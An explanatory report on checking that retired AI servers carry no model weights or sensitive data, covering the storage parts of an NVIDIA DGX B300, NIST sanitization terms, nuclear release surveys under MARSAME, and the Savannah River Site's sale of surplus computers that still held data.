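# Verifying that retired AI hardware carries no model weights or sensitive data

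## What can remain on AI hardware when it leaves a secure facility

Data centres that train and run AI models regularly replace their hardware. Drives fail, newer chips displace older ones, and whole machines go back to their suppliers. Much of this equipment has held model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. It may also have held training data, users' prompts, encryption keys and system logs. Before a server leaves the facility, someone has to show that it no longer holds any of this data.

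Verifying that retired hardware carries no sensitive data is hard because the check must establish an absence. An inspector who finds nothing has learned only that one method found nothing in the locations it checked. Data may remain where the method does not reach, or on a part that nobody thought to inspect. Even small gaps matter, because reading 99% of a 3.84 TB drive leaves 38.4 GB unread, enough for 38 billion weights at 8 bits each or more than a billion 32-byte encryption keys.

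Verification starts with a list of every part that can hold data. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the federal guidance on erasing media. In its July 2025 draft, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025) assume that an organization already knows where its information is, and warn that one that does not "will likely lose control of some media containing sensitive data". For an AI server, the list includes more than the drives at the front.

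### Basic terms

*Storage media* means any part that holds data, including drives, memory chips and the small flash chips on circuit boards. *Sanitization* makes data on storage media infeasible to recover with a stated level of effort. The definition must include the level of effort because a laboratory that unsolders the chips and reads them directly can recover much more than a buyer who plugs a used drive into a laptop.

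NIST grades sanitization by the kind of data recovery it prevents. *Clearing* a drive means using ordinary commands on every location a user can address, which prevents simple recovery. *Purging* prevents laboratory recovery and leaves the device usable where possible. *Destroying* also prevents laboratory recovery but leaves the media unable to store data. *Cryptographic erase* means destroying the key to encrypted data so that nobody can read the remaining ciphertext. It takes moments even on a very large drive, but it fails if a copy of the key survives elsewhere or if some of the data reached the drive unencrypted.

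NIST currently uses *verification* to mean confirming that the sanitization operation completed successfully, and *validation* to mean confirming that it effectively sanitized the target data. A drive's success code after an erase command is evidence for verification, but it isn't enough for validation, because a firmware fault could make the command skip part of the flash and leave data in place while the drive still returns the same code.

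*Chain of custody* is the record of who held each numbered item from removal to final disposal. Without it, a valid erasure certificate may describe a different drive from the one being shipped. A *false release* occurs when an item is released as clean while it still holds data.

### How much room a model needs

The size of a model's weights in bytes is the number of parameters (individual weights) times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. A model with 1 trillion parameters takes up 1 TB at 8 bits per parameter and 2 TB at 16. A 7.68 TB drive, a common size for data-centre flash, can hold seven complete copies at 8 bits or three at 16. At 4 bits, which some recent accelerators support for running models, it can hold fifteen.

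A checkpoint, the snapshot that a training program saves so that it can resume after a crash, is larger than the weights alone because it usually contains other data too. If the program keeps a 32-bit master copy of each weight and two 32-bit running averages that it uses to adjust the weight, the checkpoint takes up 12 bytes per parameter. For the trillion-parameter model, that is 12 TB, which is too much for a 7.68 TB drive. But the weights make up only a third of the checkpoint, so even a partial checkpoint may contain all of them.

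A part's capacity limits how much of a model can leave on it, but even a tiny part can hold a valuable secret. A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, so a 4 MB flash chip, far too small for any large model, has room for 125,000 keys. If one of them unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights on a separate drive, the chip matters as much as the drive.

### One server, part by part

The DGX B300 is a useful example because its maker, NVIDIA, documents it in detail. It is a server ten rack units high, built around eight accelerators, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in AI work. The table's capacities for the server's own parts come from the user guide (NVIDIA, 2025). The likely contents are inferred from what each part does and may differ at a given facility.

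| Part | Keeps data without power? | What it is likely to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Eight cache drives, 3.84 TB each | Yes | Weights, checkpoints, training data |
| Two boot drives, 1.92 TB each | Yes | Operating system, logs, credentials, stray copies of prompts or weights |
| Host memory, 2 to 4 TB | No | Weights during loading, batches of data, prompts, keys in use |
| Accelerator memory, eight times 288 GB | No | Weights, prompts in process, intermediate results |
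| Eight cluster network cards | Firmware and settings only | Network addresses and configuration |
| Two network cards with their own processors | Working memory no; system software yes | Keys, network credentials, logs, data in transit |
| Management controller | Yes | Accounts, certificates, private keys, event logs |
| BIOS and other firmware chips | Yes | Settings, passwords, certificates |
| Network switches outside the server | Settings yes; packet buffers no | Credentials, addresses, logs |
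| Storage arrays outside the server | Yes | Whole data sets, checkpoints, weights |

The cache drives deserve the most attention. Together they hold 30.7 TB, enough for fifteen copies of the trillion-parameter model at 16 bits, and data can reach them without anyone deciding to save it there. NVIDIA says the standard software on the closely related DGX B200 includes a background program that manages cached data. This kind of cache keeps local copies of files that the server has read over the network, so an engineer may leave a copy of a model on the local drives just by loading it from central storage.

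The B300's cache drives are self-encrypting, which makes cryptographic erase possible. Self-encryption alone does not protect a drive that leaves the building, because a drive with no password set will decrypt its contents for any computer it is plugged into. The boot drives are only "software encryptable", so their data is not encrypted unless the owner turned encryption on.

Memory is the largest hazard while the machine is running, but a much smaller one when it leaves the facility. The eight accelerators have 2.3 TB of memory in total, enough to hold a complete 16-bit copy of the model at 250 GB per accelerator. Both this memory and the host memory lose their contents after power-off, though not instantly.

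Two of the network cards, from NVIDIA's BlueField-3 line, are small computers in their own right. NVIDIA's *About This Manual* lists one card in that line, though not the exact model in the DGX, as having 16 processor cores, its own management controller and 48 GB of memory, enough to hold about a twentieth of the 8-bit model. Such a card runs its own operating system, which has to be kept in storage that survives a restart. The cautious course is therefore to treat the card as a separate computer with separate media until the maker's documents for that exact model show otherwise.

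The server's main management controller is easier to overlook. This small, separate computer lets administrators start, monitor and reinstall the server remotely, and it keeps running even when too few power supplies work for the server to boot. Administrators create user accounts on it and connect it to the company's login directory. They also upload a security certificate with its private key, in a file that NVIDIA's instructions require to be unencrypted, and can install an encryption key that protects backups of the controller's settings. The controller keeps an event log and can package diagnostic data for download. This data doesn't include model weights, but a valid private key or an administrator's password could help an intruder attack the machines that stay behind. In the B300, the controller is on a replaceable module, so it can leave the building separately from the server.

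Data can also remain on the chips that store firmware. NVIDIA's sample inventory for the B300 has 66 firmware entries, including the BIOS, the security chips, the power supplies and the switches between internal components. Several manufacturers publish a "statement of volatility", which lists the chips on a board and whether each one keeps data without power. Dell's statement for its PowerEdge XE8545 server lists a 32 MB BIOS chip, a 4 MB chip for remote management and 8 GB of flash for the management controller, all of which keep their contents. It also has a separate entry for a 16-byte BIOS password.

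These statements have limits that matter for a release decision. Dell's leaves out every optional part that is not soldered to the motherboard and refers the reader to separate documents for items such as storage controllers, so a statement that lists no user data on the board may not cover the parts most likely to hold a model. Supermicro's *Statement of Volatility (SOV)* lists whether each chip holds user data and how to erase it, but for some logic chips the only method given is a hardware programmer, which few disposal teams carry. For one of its servers, Nutanix marks the management controller's working memory as holding user data, which is erased by disconnecting mains power for two seconds, and marks the permanent flash chips as holding none. A "no user data" entry records what the manufacturer designed the chip for. It doesn't show what the chip in a particular server contains, and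 an intruder could use a chip with that label to smuggle out a key.

The erasure instructions cover fewer components than the parts list. Under "Secure Data Deletion", NVIDIA tells the owner of a B300 to start the server from an installation disk, list the solid-state drives and run an erase command on each. This procedure covers only the drives, and the commands that reset the management controller and BIOS to factory settings are in another chapter, among the examples for remote administration. Supermicro's manual for a comparable GPU server likewise describes a deletion tool for "storage devices". A technician who followed either procedure exactly would erase the drives but leave the management controller untouched.

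Other parts of the cluster can also hold sensitive data. NVIDIA's *Core Components* describes how the older H100 and H200 servers connect to one network for computation, to others for storage and management, and through a separate port to the management controller. The storage arrays hold the master copies of data sets and checkpoints, so retiring an array carries more risk than retiring any single server. Switches pass weights along in memory that loses its contents without power, but they keep their configuration, passwords and logs. NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* allows for a customer's cluster to be in a commercial data centre run by another company, where the staff who carry equipment to the loading dock may not work for the owner of the data.

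### Fragments of a model

Large models are seldom stored in one piece. When eight accelerators share a model, software splits the weights into parts, called shards, and loads one into each accelerator's memory. Training programs often save checkpoints the same way, with each process writing its own file. Each file can also be split across drives. NVIDIA configures the eight cache drives of the DGX B200 as RAID 0, which cuts files into blocks and writes the blocks to the drives in turn. A 1 TB weights file stored this way leaves about 125 GB on each drive, and no drive has a complete copy.

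Splitting the weights across eight drives gives some protection, because one-eighth of the weights will not run as a model. But all eight drives are in the same chassis, and a company that buys the whole server, or a pallet of drives from the same room, may well receive all of them. An operator who erases seven drives but misses the eighth still releases 125 billion weights.

Splitting data across drives does little to protect small files. If the blocks are 512 KB each, a key, a prompt or a page of a log usually fits inside one block and stays intact on a single drive. The B200's two boot drives are worse because NVIDIA mirrors them, so erasing one leaves a full copy on the other.

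Sharding also makes the inspector's job harder. If a drive holds only every eighth block of a known weights file, an inspector can't find the file by searching for its name or comparing a checksum of the whole file. The drive contains a long run of unlabeled numbers, and a tool that looks for complete files will report that the drive is empty.

### Why the hardware leaves

NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Service Manual* has separate procedures for replacing a cache drive, a boot drive and a network card, so a part that has held weights can leave the facility years before the server does. Warranty returns are difficult because a failed drive may no longer accept an erase command, even though its flash chips still hold the data. The owner must then rely on encryption that was in place before the failure, or keep the drive and give up any replacement terms that require its return.

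Operators remove whole machines when newer ones make better use of the same space and power. Mark Parsons, who directs the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, told ITPro in *The long goodnight* that new generations of processors used to arrive about every two years and now more often arrive every year. He does not think this shortens the life of supercomputers. Summit, a US Department of Energy machine, ran from June 2018 to November 2024. Simon McIntosh-Smith, director of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, says the largest cloud companies, by contrast, retire their newest accelerators from front-line use as soon as the next model appears. The chips move to another part of the company, where they may run services for customers.

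For data security, a server leaves a secure facility when it moves from a closed research cluster to a general customer service, even within the same company, because the rules that protected the weights no longer cover it. Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft asked for "increased scrutiny" of internal transfers on legal and regulatory grounds, and the case for scrutiny is at least as strong when the hardware has held model weights.

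The rest is resold or recycled, in very large numbers. *What we've learned in 10 years of data center circularity* (Gassmann and Ellis) reports that Google recovered about 8.8 million components from retired data-centre hardware in 2024 for reuse or resale. More than 3 million of them were hard drives that the company had wiped. According to Google's *Driving circularity through waste minimization efforts*, staff take retired equipment apart, keep or sell the parts that still work, and send the remainder for recycling to recover metals. These are Google's own figures and cover its whole fleet rather than AI servers alone, but they show the scale at which a check has to work. If wiping failed on one drive in 100,000, a low rate chosen for illustration, 30 out of 3 million drives would be released each year without having been properly wiped.

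There is much less evidence on the resale price of used accelerators, and neither Google nor the researchers whom ITPro interviewed give one. Parsons says the supplier of a big system normally keeps the right to dispose of it, and the operator often pays less for the hardware in return. The large manufacturers then resell the returned equipment, recycle it, or use it as spares for systems of the same age. An operator who takes that discount has promised, years ahead, to hand over working hardware. Unless the contract exempts the drives and other parts that keep data, the operator can no longer choose to shred them and has to rely on sanitization that leaves them fit for sale.

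## Radiation release surveys of equipment leaving nuclear sites

Nuclear sites have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Tools, pumps, vehicles and office furniture go into areas where people handle radioactive material, and the site eventually wants to reuse, sell or scrap them. Most of these items are clean, but a few carry invisible contamination. In a *release survey*, staff measure an item for contamination to decide whether it may leave a controlled area.

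The most developed method for such surveys is in the *Multi-Agency Radiation Survey and Assessment of Materials and Equipment Manual* (MARSAME), published in 2009 by the US Department of Defense, Department of Energy, Environmental Protection Agency and Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It supplements an older manual on surveying sites and covers movable items, from hand tools to truckloads of concrete rubble.

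MARSAME covers only radioactivity, so a computer could pass the survey with every file still on its drive. The Savannah River nuclear site sold surplus computers that still held their data. The method matters here because it requires the people in charge to decide in advance what rate of false releases they can accept, and then check that their instruments can keep to that rate.

### Sorting items by their history

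A release survey starts with an item's history. EPA's *Initial Assessment of Materials and Equipment* classifies an item as *impacted* if it has a reasonable potential to hold radioactivity above background, the level already present from natural sources and fallout. Everything else is *non-impacted* and gets no further radiological investigation. A contaminated item misclassified as non-impacted will therefore leave the site without being checked with a detector.

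Staff sort items using four kinds of evidence. They look at the item, read its records, and work out what it was used for and near, which the manual calls process knowledge. They can also take *sentinel measurements*, which are readings where contamination is most likely to show, such as the mouth of a ventilation duct. If any of the four points to contamination, the item is classed as impacted. A clean sentinel reading isn't enough to class it as not impacted, because a surveyor can't directly measure the inside of a machine without opening it.

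One of the manual's examples is a pump that circulated purified water. The maintenance records show no radioactivity, the operating records show no event that could have let any in, and samples of the water are clean. The site may therefore treat the inside of the pump as non-impacted without taking it apart. This inference is reasonable, but it depends on the records being complete. At the other extreme is an outdoor yard where surplus metal of unknown origin has piled up for years. The site has to measure this metal because it has no history to reason from.

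Sentinel readings can also be misleading. Workers often cap, seal or clean the openings of contaminated equipment to reduce their own exposure, so a wipe taken there may come up clean even if the inside is contaminated. The EPA warns surveyors to avoid these altered access points.

Sites can make the sorting easier by covering an item's openings and fitting filters to its air inlets before it goes in. The surveyor can later measure the filters, and a clean filter suggests that little contaminated dust reached the parts behind it. A site can also sort the parts of a large machine separately. For example, the bucket and tyres of a front loader may be impacted while its engine and cab interior are not.

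### Setting an action level and a decision rule

Surveyors measure an impacted item against an *action level*, the threshold at which the decision about the item changes. EPA's *Identify Inputs to the Decision* lists several things this level can be based on, including public dose limits, transport rules and a waste site's acceptance terms. Surface limits are often given in becquerels per square centimetre (Bq/cm²), where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

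A single item may have to meet several limits. A DOE order that the manual uses as an example sets separate limits for average surface activity over a square metre, maximum activity over 100 cm², and activity that rubs off. A cabinet with a low average could still fail because of one hot spot on a handle.

Mixtures complicate the limit further, since some radionuclides (radioactive forms of an element) are more harmful than others. Suppose 40% of the activity comes from a radionuclide with a limit of 1.4 Bq/cm², another 40% from one with a limit of 0.28, and the remaining 20% from one with a limit of 0.14. The limit for the total is then:

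1 ÷ (0.40/1.4 + 0.40/0.28 + 0.20/0.14) = 0.32 Bq/cm²

This works only if the shares are known and fairly stable. If they aren't, EPA says the best approach may be to apply the strictest individual limit, here 0.14, to everything.

Field instruments cannot detect some radionuclides, such as tritium and iron-55. A surveyor can send samples to a laboratory or estimate the amount from a radionuclide that is easier to detect, though the estimate's accuracy depends on how reliable the ratio between the two is. Cobalt-60 can stand in for iron-55 at a power reactor because both form by activation and corrosion and have similar chemistry. Some people have proposed caesium-137 as a stand-in for technetium-99, but the two differ in chemistry and escape from a reactor by different routes.

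The planners next choose the *survey unit*, the amount of material that one decision covers. For hand tools, it is usually a single tool. For rubble, it may be one truckload if the dose limit behind the action level assumes a driver sitting in front of that much rubble.

The decision rule is then written as an if-then statement. For a cabinet, the rule might be that staff release it for reuse if the average activity on its surfaces is below the action level, and otherwise keep it under radiological control. This first version assumes the true activity is known. In practice staff rely on measurements, which are uncertain, so the version they apply specifies a measuring technique and a statistical test. In EPA's simplest example, hand tools can be released if surveyors scan all the surfaces with a method that meets the survey's objectives and no result exceeds the action level.

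The rule also has to be workable. A box counter, a chamber that measures a whole item at once, might take five minutes per item, plus a minute to swap items. It could then measure ten items an hour, or 240 a day if it ran continuously. A site that needs to clear more must buy another counter or choose a different method.

### Deciding how much of an item to measure

Under MARSAME, surveyors put the most effort into items most likely to exceed the limit. EPA's *Develop a Survey Design* assigns items with the highest potential to exceed the limit to Class 1, such as processing equipment that touched radioactive material. Class 1 is also the default when the level of radioactivity is unknown, and it generally includes items that workers have already cleaned. Class 2 items, which might include electrical panels or water pipes, could have come into contact with radioactive material but probably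 don't exceed the limit. Class 3 items have little or no potential for contamination, but the evidence isn't strong enough to call them non-impacted.

In Class 1, surveyors must measure the entire item. In Class 2, they can measure part of it, and the size of that part depends on how easily the instrument can tell a clean item from a contaminated one:

share to measure = (10 − Δ/σ) ÷ 10

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measurements, and Δ is the distance between the action level and the *discrimination limit*, a value the planners want the survey to distinguish reliably from the action level. The manual calls the range between them the gray region. If Δ is three times σ, surveyors measure 70% of the item, and if it is seven times σ, 30%. They round up to the next 10% and never measure less than 10%. For Class 3 items, however, the planners can justify measuring less than 10%, and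 the survey may cover only the places most likely to be contaminated.

To measure 30% of a desk, a surveyor can scan about 30% of the top, the legs and the insides of the drawers. The surveyor can also scan all of the drawer handles and feet, where contamination is more likely, and less of everything else. Either way, the site infers the condition of the unmeasured 70% from the item's history. An item in too low a class gets too little scrutiny, and EPA notes that the site could then release something it should have kept.

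The choice of survey technique depends on the item. *Scanning*, which means moving a detector over a surface at a steady speed and distance, is often the simplest and most practical. A surveyor scanning a hand tool has to change grip partway through to measure the handle. Scanning is quick, but small changes in speed or distance affect the reading, which makes radioactivity close to background levels hard to find.

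With a *fixed measurement*, the detector stays in place for a set time, which controls speed and distance and allows a longer count. Whole-item counters such as the box counter are the most extreme form, with detectors that measure an item from many sides. They give a good average, but their calibration assumes a certain arrangement of radioactivity inside the item. EPA's *Implement the Survey Design* cautions that fixed measurements are not typically a way to find small areas of high activity, because averaging can hide a small hot spot. For large, complicated and valuable machines, surveyors can combine fixed measurements at a calculated number of points with scanning between them.

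Wipe tests, or smears, measure only the activity that rubs off a surface. The surveyor wipes a patch with filter paper and measures the activity on the paper. US transport guidelines assume that the paper picks up 10% of the activity on the surface, but the real fraction is unknown and varies between wipes.

None of these techniques solves the problem of hidden surfaces. Alpha particles are especially easy to block, even with dust, water or the paint a surveyor uses to mark the spot. EPA says that large machines may have to be partly or completely disassembled before their hidden surfaces can be measured.

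### The two decision errors

A site deciding whether to release an item can err by releasing a contaminated one or by holding back a clean one. EPA's *Statistical Basis for MARSAME Surveys* (2015) treats the decision as a test of a *null hypothesis*, the assumption that stands unless the measurements are strong enough to reject it. A Type I error means rejecting that assumption when it is true, and a Type II error means keeping it when it is false. Releasing a contaminated item is therefore a Type I error if the null hypothesis is that the item is contaminated, but a Type II error if the null hypothesis is that it is clean.

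| Starting assumption | Type I error | Type II error | Who must produce the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is not clean ("Scenario A") | False release | Clean item held back | Owner |
| Item is clean ("Scenario B") | Clean item held back | False release | Regulator |

If the action level is above zero, planners generally start by assuming that the item is not clean. A noisy or careless survey then tends to keep the item on site, because poor data can't overturn the assumption. If they instead start by assuming that the item is clean, poor data tends to lead to its release, because a weak instrument finds no contamination to overturn the assumption.

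If the limit is zero above background, the survey has to start from the assumption that the item is clean, since no measurement can show that activity is exactly zero. The safeguard is the discrimination limit, the smallest amount the survey must be able to detect, which the surveyors have to agree on with the regulator. Without it, an item could be found "indistinguishable from background" only because the detector was not sensitive enough.

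When the item is presumed not clean, a result just under the action level isn't low enough. The pass line is:

pass line = action level − 1.645 × σ

The factor 1.645 corresponds to a 5% false-release rate for an item exactly at the action level, if measurement errors follow a normal distribution. In an EPA example, the action level is 10,000 Bq/m² (1 Bq/cm²), the discrimination limit is 3,000 Bq/m², and the measurement uncertainty is 2,000 Bq/m². The pass line is therefore 10,000 − 1.645 × 2,000 = 6,710 Bq/m². An item that measures 8,000 Bq/m² is below the action level but stays on site, because its true activity could plausibly be above 10,000 Bq/m². An item whose true activity is at the discrimination limit has about a 97% chance of passing.

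The 5% error rate is customary, but EPA advises against applying it to every project. Wrongly releasing an item to the open market may do more damage than sending it to the wrong waste site. In scanning, planners often accept many more false alarms than misses, because checking a clean area does much less harm than missing a contaminated one.

### The smallest amount a detector can find

Even with nothing in front of it, a detector registers some counts from background radiation, and the number varies at random. To decide whether an item adds anything, the surveyor subtracts the expected background and asks whether the remainder, the net count, is too large to be chance. The threshold is the *critical value*. If the background count B and the item's count last equally long, B is above about 100, and a 5% false-alarm rate is acceptable, then:

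critical value = 2.33 × √B

With 100 background counts, this is 23.3 net counts. But an item that produces 23.3 net counts on average will land above the threshold only half the time, so the amount that the survey can find *reliably* must be larger. For a 95% chance of detection:

minimum detectable net count = 2.71 + 4.66 × √B

For 100 background counts this comes to 49.3. To turn it into an amount of contamination, the surveyor divides by the counting time t and by the efficiency ε, the count rate that the detector produces for a given amount of activity. The result is the *minimum detectable concentration* (MDC):

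MDC = (2.71 + 4.66 × √B) ÷ (t × ε)

Counting for longer also raises the background count B, but √B grows more slowly than the counting time t. Once B is large enough for the √B term to dominate the formula, quadrupling the counting time roughly halves the MDC.

The minimum detectable concentration (MDC) describes how sensitive a survey method is, so surveyors should calculate it before the survey to check that the method is good enough. They should compare each result with the critical value. Using the MDC as the alarm threshold is common, but EPA calls it incorrect because an item with contamination exactly at the MDC would go undetected half the time instead of 5% of the time. EPA also tells surveyors to record the actual result and its uncertainty, even when the result is negative, and never to write only "less than MDC".

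### A worked example: a steel cabinet

Figures from separate examples in MARSAME can be combined into a full calculation for a cabinet, though MARSAME doesn't include one itself. Suppose a site wants to sell a steel cabinet from a controlled area, and the cabinet's surfaces may carry the mixture described above, with an action level of 0.32 Bq/cm².

The surveyor first measures background for 6,000 seconds and gets 108 counts, or 0.018 per second. A 3,000-second count at one spot on the cabinet should then give about 54 counts from background alone. Because the two counting times differ, the formula for the critical value changes slightly:

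1.645 × √(54 × 1.5) = 14.8

A spot that gives at least 15 net counts, or 69 in total, holds some radioactivity above background. The minimum detectable net count is 2.71 + 2 × 14.8, or 32.3.

The detector's efficiency averages 0.42 counts per second per Bq/cm², with an uncertainty of 10%. To be cautious, the surveyor uses 0.35, near the low end of the likely range. The MDC is 32.3 ÷ (3,000 × 0.35), or about 0.03 Bq/cm². This is a tenth of the action level, so the method is easily sensitive enough.

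Now suppose the spot gives 90 counts. The net count is 36, well over the critical value, so the spot is contaminated. At the average efficiency, the activity is about 0.03 Bq/cm². If the site allows no detectable activity, the cabinet cannot leave. If the limit is 0.32 Bq/cm² and the cabinet is presumed not clean, the highest passing result is about 0.26 Bq/cm² after allowing for uncertainty in counting and efficiency, so the spot passes comfortably. A certificate marked only "surveyed and released" therefore omits which rule the site applied, which the buyer may need to know.

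This was also only one spot. If the cabinet is 1.8 m high, 0.9 m wide and 0.45 m deep, its outer and inner surfaces total about 11.3 m², or 1,134 patches of 100 cm². The table shows the time needed to count every patch with one detector, using EPA's version of the formula for low counts and the cautious efficiency of 0.35.

| Time per patch | MDC (Bq/cm²) | Time for the whole cabinet |
|---|---|---|
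| 1 minute | 0.29 | 19 hours |
| 3 minutes | 0.14 | 57 hours |
| 5 minutes | 0.10 | 95 hours |
| 50 minutes | 0.03 | 945 hours |

One-minute counts only just meet the 0.32 limit. If the site didn't know the mixture and had to use 0.14, one-minute counts would be too short, and even three-minute counts would leave no margin. No site would spend 95 hours on a steel cabinet, so it would scan the cabinet, put it through a large enough whole-item counter, or use the cabinet's history to justify measuring less of it. Each of these saves time by giving up some sensitivity, ability to find hot spots, or coverage.

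After taking the measurements, staff review the data quality and compare the results with the limit, either directly or with a statistical test. If an item fails, they look for the cause before deciding whether to clean it, keep it or send it to a waste site. Finally, they document the result.

### How contaminated items have got out

Contaminated material left nuclear sites long before MARSAME existed. In a 1981 circular, *Control of Radioactively Contaminated Material*, the NRC reviewed events in which nuclear power plants had released contamination in ordinary trash and in scrap they sold. It blamed breakdowns in the plants' control programs, including inadequate survey techniques, untrained surveyors and unsuitable release limits. The plants had a system for checking material, but it failed in how they measured contamination and what limit they applied, two decisions that sites following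 MARSAME would later put in writing.

A follow-up NRC notice in 1985, on surveys of reactor waste, warned that radioactivity too faint to detect on individual items can add up when a plant puts many of them in one bag. It also noted that a small hand-held probe loses sensitivity as it moves and can't easily cover a large area. The notice recommended a final measurement of each full bag or drum with a more sensitive detector, in a place with low background radiation.

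In the best-known case of contaminated scrap, nobody did a release survey. A hospital in Ciudad Juárez, Mexico, had kept an unused radiotherapy machine in storage for years. In late 1983 a worker took it apart and sold it to a scrapyard, and cobalt-60 pellets from inside it ended up in steel that foundries made into reinforcing bars and table parts. A radiation detector at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico revealed the contamination in January 1984, when a truck carrying some of the bars happened to pass it. The NRC later published an account, *Contaminated Mexican Steel Incident*. Although the machine didn't come from a nuclear site, the case shows what happens when equipment is passed on without a record of its history. Almost any radiation detector would have found the cobalt once the source was open, but nobody at the scrapyard had a reason to use one.

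MARSAME addresses the causes of the power-plant releases fairly directly, by having trained staff calculate what a detector can find and by using an explicit limit. It helps less when an item's history is missing. It treats unknown items as Class 1 by default, but only after someone has recognized that they are impacted, so an item that never enters the process is not classified.

### What the method relies on

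Radiation surveys work because radioactive material emits particles or rays on its own. A surveyor with a suitable detector can pick these up without operating the item or knowing exactly where the contamination is, as long as nothing blocks the path. Most of the difficult cases in MARSAME are ones where something blocks the radiation, such as alpha emitters under paint or weak emitters inside a pump. A powered-off drive emits no comparable signal to show whether it holds data.

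Surveyors must also know the detector's sensitivity, which they establish by measuring a source of known strength. In one of EPA's examples, the calibration of a surface monitor has an uncertainty of about 8%, and nearly half of the variance comes from possible unevenness in the calibration source, which longer counting would not reduce. A surveyor who considers only the randomness of the counts will therefore underestimate the uncertainty. The calculated minimum detectable concentration (MDC) will also be too low if the real surface is rougher or dirtier than the one used for calibration.

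Finally, the method assumes that harm grows with the amount of radioactive material, so missing a little contamination does little harm. This assumption justifies setting an action level above zero, averaging activity over a square metre, and releasing a cabinet with 0.03 Bq/cm² on it under a limit of 0.32 Bq/cm². The same allowance would be hard to defend for stored data, because a tiny remnant can be a complete key.

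## Surplus computers sold by the Savannah River nuclear site

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the Savannah River Site, a nuclear complex near Aiken, South Carolina. In fiscal years 1998 and 1999, the site sold more than 16,000 computers and related items to the public. Some still had data on their drives, and a radiation survey could not have detected that data.

The fullest account of the sales is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inspection of Surplus Computer Equipment Management at the Savannah River Site* (2000). The office began the inspection in November 1999 after Senator Strom Thurmond forwarded an allegation that the site had sold more than 40 hard drives containing classified or sensitive information. The inspectors call a drive "cleared" if someone had removed its data by any method, a broader meaning than NIST gives the word.

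### The rule and the people responsible for it

DOE had tightened its rules a few years before, after a similar sale in Idaho. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, investigated computers that a DOE laboratory there had sold to a salvage dealer. GAO reported in *Department of Energy* (1995) that the dealer had bought between 25 and 50 machines. Its auditors could examine only four, because he had taken the rest apart or resold them to buyers he had not recorded. Only 10 of about 900 inventory records for surplus equipment showed that someone had erased or removed the drive. DOE officials argued that GAO should assume the laboratory had sold no classified data, since the auditors had found none. GAO refused to assume this about the machines its auditors could not examine.

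*Automatic data processing equipment (ADPE)*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, required Savannah River staff to remove all data and software from every computer before transferring it to surplus. Designated computer support staff then had to attach a tag certifying that the machine was clean.

The tag's reliability depended on the person who attached it, because the rule did not require anyone else to read the drive. By contrast, DOE's rule for hazardous property requires safety officials to check an item for contamination before it gets a release tag (Code of Federal Regulations, *Items requiring special handling*, 2010).

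Westinghouse Savannah River Company, the contractor that ran the site, divided the work among several groups.

| Step | Who was responsible | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the data | The computer security officer in each part of the company, and each computer's user | Some officers left the job for someone else to do later |
| Help with larger machines | A technical department | Some users never asked for help |
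| Certify and tag the machine | Designated computer support staff | Westinghouse sold machines without certifying them |
| Sell or scrap the machine | Property management staff | They treated computers that had held sensitive data as ordinary scrap |

The worst failure was in the handoff from the security officers to the property staff. Westinghouse's security inquiry found that some officers arranged for someone to clear the drives, while others "apparently thought that this would be done after they placed the equipment in Excess", the surplus store. The property staff could not tell by looking at a drive whether it was clear, so they depended on the tag. They could have stopped the sales by turning away every untagged machine. The Office of Inspector General later recommended that Westinghouse check every machine for its certification before declaring it surplus.

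According to Route Fifty's *Oops'Energy facility fails to wipe data from surplus IT*, a DOE spokesman at the site said he did not know whether anyone was specifically responsible for wiping surplus equipment. Westinghouse's written procedures assigned the job to the security officers, but each officer interpreted it differently and nobody checked the result.

### The disk marked secret

Allied Fabricators and Constructors, a South Carolina company, was one of the site's regular buyers and paid about 10 cents a pound for surplus computers. Westinghouse received about $41,000 under the contract, which at that price comes to roughly 410,000 pounds (186 tonnes) of equipment.

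In 1999 an Allied employee found a floppy disk labelled "Secret-Restricted Data" in a computer from the site's tritium facilities. The computer was part of two trailer loads of equipment that Allied was preparing to ship to China.

The disk contained only the files that started the computer, and none were classified. Staff had labelled it secret because a disk had to carry the highest classification that its computer could process. Its sale with the label still attached showed that the process had failed, because Westinghouse's procedures for classified systems required staff to remove such markings before handing a machine over for disposal.

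A Westinghouse security official then visited Allied, and Westinghouse examined 23 hard drives and 17 floppy disks from the equipment it had sold. In most cases, staff could not tell whether a drive had been cleared until they had it back at the site. They found that "very few of the drives" had been. Five of the 23 held unclassified controlled nuclear information, which federal law protects because its release could harm public safety or national security. A desktop computer's media also held sensitive personnel information.

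Nothing in the inspectors' account suggests that Westinghouse chose the drives at random, so five in 23 isn't a reliable estimate for the rest of the equipment. The sample does show that the site had repeatedly released drives with data on them.

The most serious known loss involved the site's physical security system, which covered alarms, intruder detectors, vault rooms, access badges and closed-circuit television. Around mid-1999, Westinghouse disposed of a computer from this system and 32 disks of about 300 MB each. It recovered two of the disks, which still held data, but could not locate the other 30.

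Westinghouse assumed an adversary had all the data but judged the likely harm to be minimal. The disks could reveal the social security numbers of people with access to the system, the alarms in each monitored area, and the monitoring software. The company said the disks revealed no passwords, the software was commercially available, and the system had no connection to classified computers. It concluded that an adversary could not use the information to attack the site's security successfully.

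The Office of Inspector General disagreed and considered the loss a significant security and privacy concern. It asked DOE security specialists to review the loss and said the site should at least notify the people whose personal details might be exposed. The inspectors had good reason for caution, because Westinghouse had only two of the 32 disks to examine and presumably assessed the other 30 from what its staff knew about the system.

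Allied also did some of the screening that Westinghouse had missed. Its owner had read reports of sensitive government information reaching China and told his employees to look for storage media in the equipment. Between June and October 1999, he returned 47 hard drives, 63 optical discs and 41 floppy disks. Westinghouse destroyed all of them, and no one can now find out what they contained.

### An earlier shipment with no inventory

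Westinghouse stopped the two trailer loads before they left, but Allied had already shipped other Savannah River equipment to China around July 1999. Allied's owner believed this shipment held monitors, keyboards and cables but no hard drives. He had kept no inventory, so the inspectors could not determine what it contained.

The owner told a Westinghouse procurement official that he had a shipment bound for China, and said he waited about two weeks for any objection before letting it go. The official told the company's export control officer, who tried to identify the broker and check the name against a federal list of people and companies barred from exporting. The equipment left before she found the broker's name, but she later confirmed that the broker was not on the list.

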